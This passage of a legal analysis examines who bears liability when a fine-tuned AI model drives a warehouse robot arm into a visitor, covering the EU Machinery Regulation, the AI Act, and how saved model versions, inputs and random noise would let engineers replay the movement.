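The model's developer probably has no duties under the Machinery Regulation, because its software doesn't perform a safety function. This leaves the warehouse responsible for assessing a model it knows little about. Under the AI Act, when another company becomes responsible for a high-risk system, the original provider has to share technical documentation and known failure modes, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But this rule no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over. The warehouse would have to negotiate for the information in its contract.

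The driver could claim against all three companies under the new liability rules, provided the arm and the model also reached the market after 9 December 2026. The arm's maker would try to show that the arm followed its commands correctly. The warehouse would need to show that its risk assessment covered visitors reaching over the table, and that the speed and force limits worked. The developer would probably argue that the warehouse's recordings caused the movement.

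Engineers could test that argument if they had the camera images, the joint positions, the exact version of the model and the random noise from which it generated the movement. They could then recreate the movement and give the original model the same inputs. If only the fine-tuned model moves towards the hand, the warehouse's recordings are the likely cause. Without the saved noise, they could only estimate how often each model makes that movement. They also couldn't run the test if the developer had deleted the old version, and Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind its service rapidly. Customers should ask for saved versions and logs before they start using the robot.

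Even if the model caused the movement, a working safety system should have kept the arm slow enough near the table to prevent a serious injury. The warehouse had to design and check that system, so it would probably bear much of the responsibility, unless the arm's own safety functions had failed.
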